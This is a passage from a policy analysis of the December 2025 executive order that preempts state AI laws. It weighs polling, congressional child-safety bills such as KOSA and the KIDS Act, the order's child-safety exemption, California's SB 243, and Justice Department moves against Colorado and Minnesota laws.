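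The December 5 signers told Trump that Americans opposed preemption "by a margin of 3 to 1". The figure comes from the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, which YouGov conducted in November 2025 with a sample of 1,000 (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). YouGov asked voters whether they supported Congress using "a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Of those surveyed, 57% opposed the idea, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure.

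The institute claimed majorities against preemption "across parties", but in its own figures only 43% of Trump voters were opposed, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure. The question also mentioned putting AI policy in a military bill, which a voter might dislike without minding preemption. This probably made little difference, because the institute had asked 763 voters in June about ordinary legislation to block state regulation for ten years, and the result was almost the same, 55% to 18%.

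Responses to Common Sense Media's poll seemed to depend partly on how the questions were worded. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters in May 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025). In the survey, 59% of voters opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill, as did 50% of Republicans. When told that a ban could roll back protections for children, 70% said Congress should not impose one. 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines".

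Campaigning organisations choose which questions to ask and which answers to put first, so the most plainly worded question is the best guide. Opponents of a ban on state AI laws well outnumbered supporters even on that question. But the polls came before the order, and these questions asked about Congress blocking state laws without mentioning any federal protections in return. They are good evidence that a ban alone was unpopular, but poor evidence of how voters would judge a strong federal law that displaced state ones. The Common Sense Media poll also found that 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI, which is compatible with federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

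The House Democrats relied on weaker evidence, a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. That finding does not show whether people wanted those rules from Washington or from the states.

### Where the allies divide

Opponents could agree to reject preemption in 2025 because Congress was offering little in exchange. The Institute for Family Studies said it opposed blocking the states "without a federal standard in place", which left room for it to accept preemption if Congress passed a good standard. EPIC, a privacy group, opposed preemption more firmly. It has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The December 5 letter had asked for both a federal standard and continued state freedom, so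 both camps could sign it.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, signed the House letter against the draft order. In June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). She may not have changed her mind, since the letter objected to blocking states "without any meaningful federal alternative in place", but anyone who opposed preemption on principle would have to reject her bill too.

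The White House tried to use this division the same month. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported on 10 June that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. The Senate version of KOSA would give online platforms a "duty of care" to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. The NO FAKES Act would restrict unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

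Blackburn negotiated for the Senate side. Her office said the package would not include "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The White House also met conservative advocacy groups, including NCOSE, one of the December 5 signers. NCOSE's attendance does not mean it accepted the trade. It had good reason to hesitate, because KOSA is mainly about social media and gaming platforms and would not have been an equivalent replacement for state laws on AI chatbots.

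### The KIDS Act

A harder test for the allies was the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a House bill sponsored by Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican. It combined 12 bills on children's use of social media, online games and chatbots, and a House committee approved it in March 2026 on a party-line vote. On 26 May, 44 attorneys general told Congress that it would broadly preempt state laws, including laws on AI chatbots, and put "ineffective federal standards" in their place, according to the California Attorney General's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026). Unlike the order, an act of Congress could displace those laws directly, so the bill was the greater legal danger that spring for groups mainly concerned with state protections for children.

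Twelve of the states whose attorneys general signed in May had not joined the November letter against an AI moratorium, and ten of those twelve had Republican governors. This suggests that Republican officials find it easier to defend state power over children's safety than over AI in general, though some may have had other reasons for not signing in November.

In late June Guthrie and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a version of the bill that let states pass stricter laws. Pallone called it "a floor, not the ceiling". The House passed it 267 to 117 on 29 June, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The revised bill required platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms but did not impose the Senate bill's duty of care.

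Two groups that had signed the December 5 letter responded differently. Fairplay (2026) welcomed the vote as "a valuable step forward" but said it was "not enough". It credited bereaved parents with winning broad agreement that federal online safety law should not preempt the states. NCOSE hosted a briefing against the bill the same day. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who spoke there, warned that social media companies could use the bill as a defense when families sued them. Her objection would apply even to a federal law that let states set stricter rules, because a company might cite a weak national standard to argue in court that it had done enough.

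The two groups now disagreed about how strong a federal law had to be, since the revised bill had largely conceded the states' right to go further. Civil liberties groups had a different complaint. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the Senate to reject the package as an attempt to control people's browsing and private messages in *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (2026).

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and a leading supporter of KOSA, had already called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously sent KOSA to the full Senate (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced three other children's bills the same day, and the four together covered AI chatbots and addictive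 design.

In November, 45 attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version of KOSA because it would set minimum standards while preserving the states' authority to enforce their own laws, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress to Pass Kids Online* (2026). Virginia's attorney general was still promoting that appeal on 25 November. At the start of December 2026, neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act had become law, and the White House trade had not gone through. Any of these bills, including Schatz's repeal of the order, will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

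## Whether the order threatens state child-safety laws

### The case for the order

In section 1 of the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump argues that state-by-state regulation creates a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He has a point, because a developer usually offers the same model everywhere and must follow each state's rules or give up its customers in that state. Much of the cost is also fixed. A large company can spread a legal team's salaries over hundreds of millions of users, while a ten-person firm needs much of the same advice and has little revenue to pay for it. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, has made the same complaint.

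Supporters add that children would still have legal protection without special AI laws. In a letter published by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, the signers urged the Commerce Department to evaluate state laws carefully and wrote that "existing laws of general applicability" already protect consumers from many AI risks. The families suing Character.AI and OpenAI are relying largely on ordinary liability law. But they sued after their children had died, while a law on chatbot design is meant to prevent the harm.

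Trump also said he was targeting only "the most onerous and excessive laws", and wrote that the national framework should ensure "that children are protected". David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped shape the order, apparently gave Republican governors' offices a similar assurance about child-safety laws.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is less persuasive for most child-safety rules than for rules on training and testing models, because a company can apply most child-safety rules to one state's users alone. But the company still has to work out which users are children, and fifty different methods of checking age would be a real burden.

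### What the child-safety exemption covers

Fairplay, a critic of the order, wrote in *AI Executive Order Still Puts Children at Risk* (2025) that the order "says it exempts child safety laws from preemption", but doubted that it would do so in practice. In the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*, Casey Mock, a lawyer who teaches technology policy at Duke University, argued that the exemption covers only what the White House proposes to Congress. In his view, the Justice Department could still sue over a child-safety law, and the Commerce Department could still withhold money because of one. He accused Sacks of misleading governors about this.

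Mock is right about the text. The exemption in section 8(b)(i) limits only "the legislative recommendation". Under section 3, the AI Litigation Task Force must challenge laws that conflict with the policy in section 2, which does not mention children. Sections 4 (the list of onerous laws), 5 (grant conditions) and 7 ("truthful outputs") also contain no exception for child-safety laws. Trump's promise in section 1 to protect children concerns the future national framework. He does not repeat it in the next paragraph, which covers what his administration must do "until such a national standard exists".

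The exemption is weak even where it applies. It protects only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so the White House could propose preempting a children's law that it considered unconstitutional. Under section 9(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a state could not sue to enforce the exemption even if it covered lawsuits and grants.

Mock overstates when he says the choice of targets is "entirely up to the whims of David Sacks". The Secretary of Commerce writes the list and the Attorney General decides whom to sue, though both must consult Sacks. The order does not direct them to target children's laws, and they could choose not to. The exemption gives states some indication of the administration's intentions, but it does not restrain the officials who carry out most of the order.

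Fairplay had a different reason for doubt, saying that the technology industry had promoted a preemption proposal in Congress in 2025 by claiming that it exempted child-safety laws, although the proposal would still have overridden state limits on addictive algorithms and protections for children's data. Fairplay also pointed out that children suffer when their parents lose protection from AI. Trump did not define "child safety protections" in the order, so officials could read the phrase narrowly and leave out laws that protect children along with everyone else.

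### California's chatbot law as an example

SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, is one of those mixed laws. Two of its main rules, the three-hourly reminders and the measures against sexually explicit material, protect only users the company knows are minors. Others, such as the suicide protocol, protect all users. A company must also disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured because a company broke the law can sue.

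Under section 8, the White House could not propose that Congress preempt the rules for minors, but it could probably propose preempting the general disclosure rule. The suicide protocol is harder to classify because it protects both teenagers and adults.

The Commerce Department could ignore that division when drawing up its list. The list must include laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 243 compels several disclosures, including the reminders to children. Courts are often lenient towards requirements to state a plain fact, such as that a chatbot is not human. But the department can list the law without a court ruling if it considers the law onerous.

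The Task Force would find SB 243 harder to attack. The law applies equally to companies from every state, so the Commerce Clause argument looks weak. A free-speech claim is more plausible and could challenge both the disclosure requirements and the limits on what a chatbot produces for children. But a judge who found one rule unconstitutional could normally strike it down and leave the others in force.

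Sections 6 and 7 of the order matter less here. Section 6 concerns reporting and disclosure, so it could affect the annual reports and perhaps the notices to users, but not the suicide protocol itself. The theory in section 7 barely applies, because requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine makes it more truthful, and a company does not falsify anything by refusing to produce sexual images for a child.

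The funding conditions are the greatest danger to the rules for minors because they apply to a law as a whole. If the Commerce Department listed SB 243 only because of its annual reporting requirement, California would still become ineligible for its leftover broadband money under section 5(a). Under section 5(b), another agency could ask the state to promise not to enforce the law, including the parts written for children, while a grant ran. The promise would bind only the state, so it probably would not stop families from suing companies under SB 243.

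### The Justice Department in Colorado and Minnesota

The first state law that the Justice Department tried to overturn after the order was Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination, which is not a child-safety law. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. The department alleged that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". Its announcement did not rely on either of the arguments that Trump names in section 3 of the order, interstate commerce and preemption by federal regulations.

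Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the federal intervention in xAI's lawsuit as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado was the obvious place to start because its act was the only state AI law Trump had singled out in the order, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the original rules by July. But efforts to amend and delay the act were already under way when xAI sued, so the repeal was not due solely to the federal government.

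The department came much closer to a child-safety law in Minnesota. In May 2026 Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606, which bars websites and apps from letting users "nudify" real people by using AI to turn ordinary photographs of them into nude images. The House had passed it 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. Attorney General Keith Ellison said the law would protect all Minnesotans, "most especially our children" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026).

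xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it comment on a case without becoming a party. The filing invoked Trump's December order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security".

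The Justice Department said it shared Minnesota's aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery but objected that the state's law, HF 1606, went further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Federal law punishes only those who act knowingly, and for images of adults it applies only if the person has not consented. HF 1606 has neither limit. The department argued that the law could even cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, because its definition of an "intimate part" includes a breast or an inner thigh.

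Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "steeply" favoured the state (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). His order cited a study that found users made about three million sexualised images, roughly 23,000 of them showing children, in the first 11 days after a social media site launched an AI editing tool. He did not decide the free-speech question, so xAI could still win.

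This case fits Mock's reading of the order better than Sacks's assurance. The exemption did not stop the department from citing the order against a law that the state was defending partly as a protection for children. Still, HF 1606 protects people of all ages, and the department neither sued Minnesota nor took a position on whether the judge should suspend the law. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and a free-speech foundation also thought that some of the law's wording went too far, so the department's complaint about the wording was not just a favour to industry.

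The Justice Department took on a different kind of AI work in November by creating a task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department cannot penalise a state under section 5(a) until it has published its list of onerous laws and a notice setting out the funding conditions. It had published neither by late June, more than three months after both were due, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Arielle Roth, who runs the department's broadband agency, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that there was "no final decision" on the notice but that the outcome would "comply with the law", Roll Call reported.

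The notice had still not appeared on 29 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). So no state had yet lost broadband money under the order because of its AI laws, including those about children. The missing list also held up the FCC's proceeding under section 6.

But states could not use the money in the meantime, because the department had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for telling them how they could spend it. The delay affected states with no AI laws as much as California. Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asked the department to release the guidance. In early September it had offered to pay for more network building, which could reduce the sum it can threaten to withhold. It left other uses to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband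 grants* (2026).

Broadband money can put pressure on a state, as California found in a separate dispute. The administration offered the state $1.42 billion for its main network grant on condition that it stop enforcing its own broadband laws against companies that receive the money. The condition covers California's rules on affordable plans and net neutrality and lasts for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). California took the money but said it still wanted to enforce some of those rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The condition does not concern AI, but it closely resembles the promises that agencies are to consider under section 5(b). California's decision is also a reason to doubt that a rich state would refuse such terms.

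The Federal Trade Commission also missed its deadline. Its proposal on "truthful outputs" came in July, nearly four months late, and was not aimed at child-safety laws.

### White House pressure and the March framework

The White House acted without waiting for the agencies. It phoned state legislators directly and intervened in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, which called the approach "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole". In February 2026 it opposed Utah's HB 286 outright. The bill, from a Republican legislator, would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children.

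HB 286 did not become law. It might have failed without White House opposition, since most bills fail, and it covered more than child safety. But the White House opposed a bill that included child protections, and it did not need to sue anyone or withhold money to do so. The exemption does not cover informal pressure such as a telephone call, and an outsider would have trouble learning how many other bills such pressure has changed.

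On 20 March the White House published the legislative recommendation that section 8 called for. Axios describes it as a four-page list of priorities rather than a detailed plan. It kept an exemption for children's laws, but a narrower one than Trump had promised. The order spares state AI laws relating to "child safety protections", while under the recommendation Congress would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material.

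A ban on abuse material clearly fits that description because it applies to everyone and to any technology, but SB 243 may not, because it applies only to companion chatbots. A federal law that followed the framework's wording could therefore preempt SB 243's rules specific to minors, unless Congress added a broader exemption. The framework has no legal force, but it weakens the one part of the defenders' argument that the order's text supported.

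### Whether states held back

Mock thought the order could discourage legislators even if courts later rejected it. States have to pass budgets during their legislative sessions, and a threat to money they were counting on could leave a gap in those budgets. He also thought the 90-day deadlines were designed to influence the 2026 sessions. The March deadline passed without a list, which removed the most direct threat but left legislators unsure which laws might cost their state money.

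Six months after the order, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Minnesota passed its nudification ban, and California followed SB 243 with Adam's Law. But neither is one of the smaller conservative states most exposed to the funding threat. Utah's experience is more relevant to those states, though it is only one case.

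The number of new laws cannot rule out a chilling effect, because it doesn't show whether sponsors weakened bills or decided not to introduce them. It is better evidence against the stronger claim that the order would stop states from protecting children.

States can also protect children without passing AI laws. Mock listed product liability, taxes, state contracts and insurance rules among the powers that the order leaves alone, along with design standards such as requiring AI products for minors to identify themselves as artificial. That requirement is less safe from the order than he suggested, because it would itself be a state AI law and the Commerce Department could list it.

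Older consumer laws are safer from the order. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging it had deceived the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe. They relied on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan. In November, the law firm WilmerHale advised AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general and to check that any voluntary commitments were consistent with their duties under state and local law.
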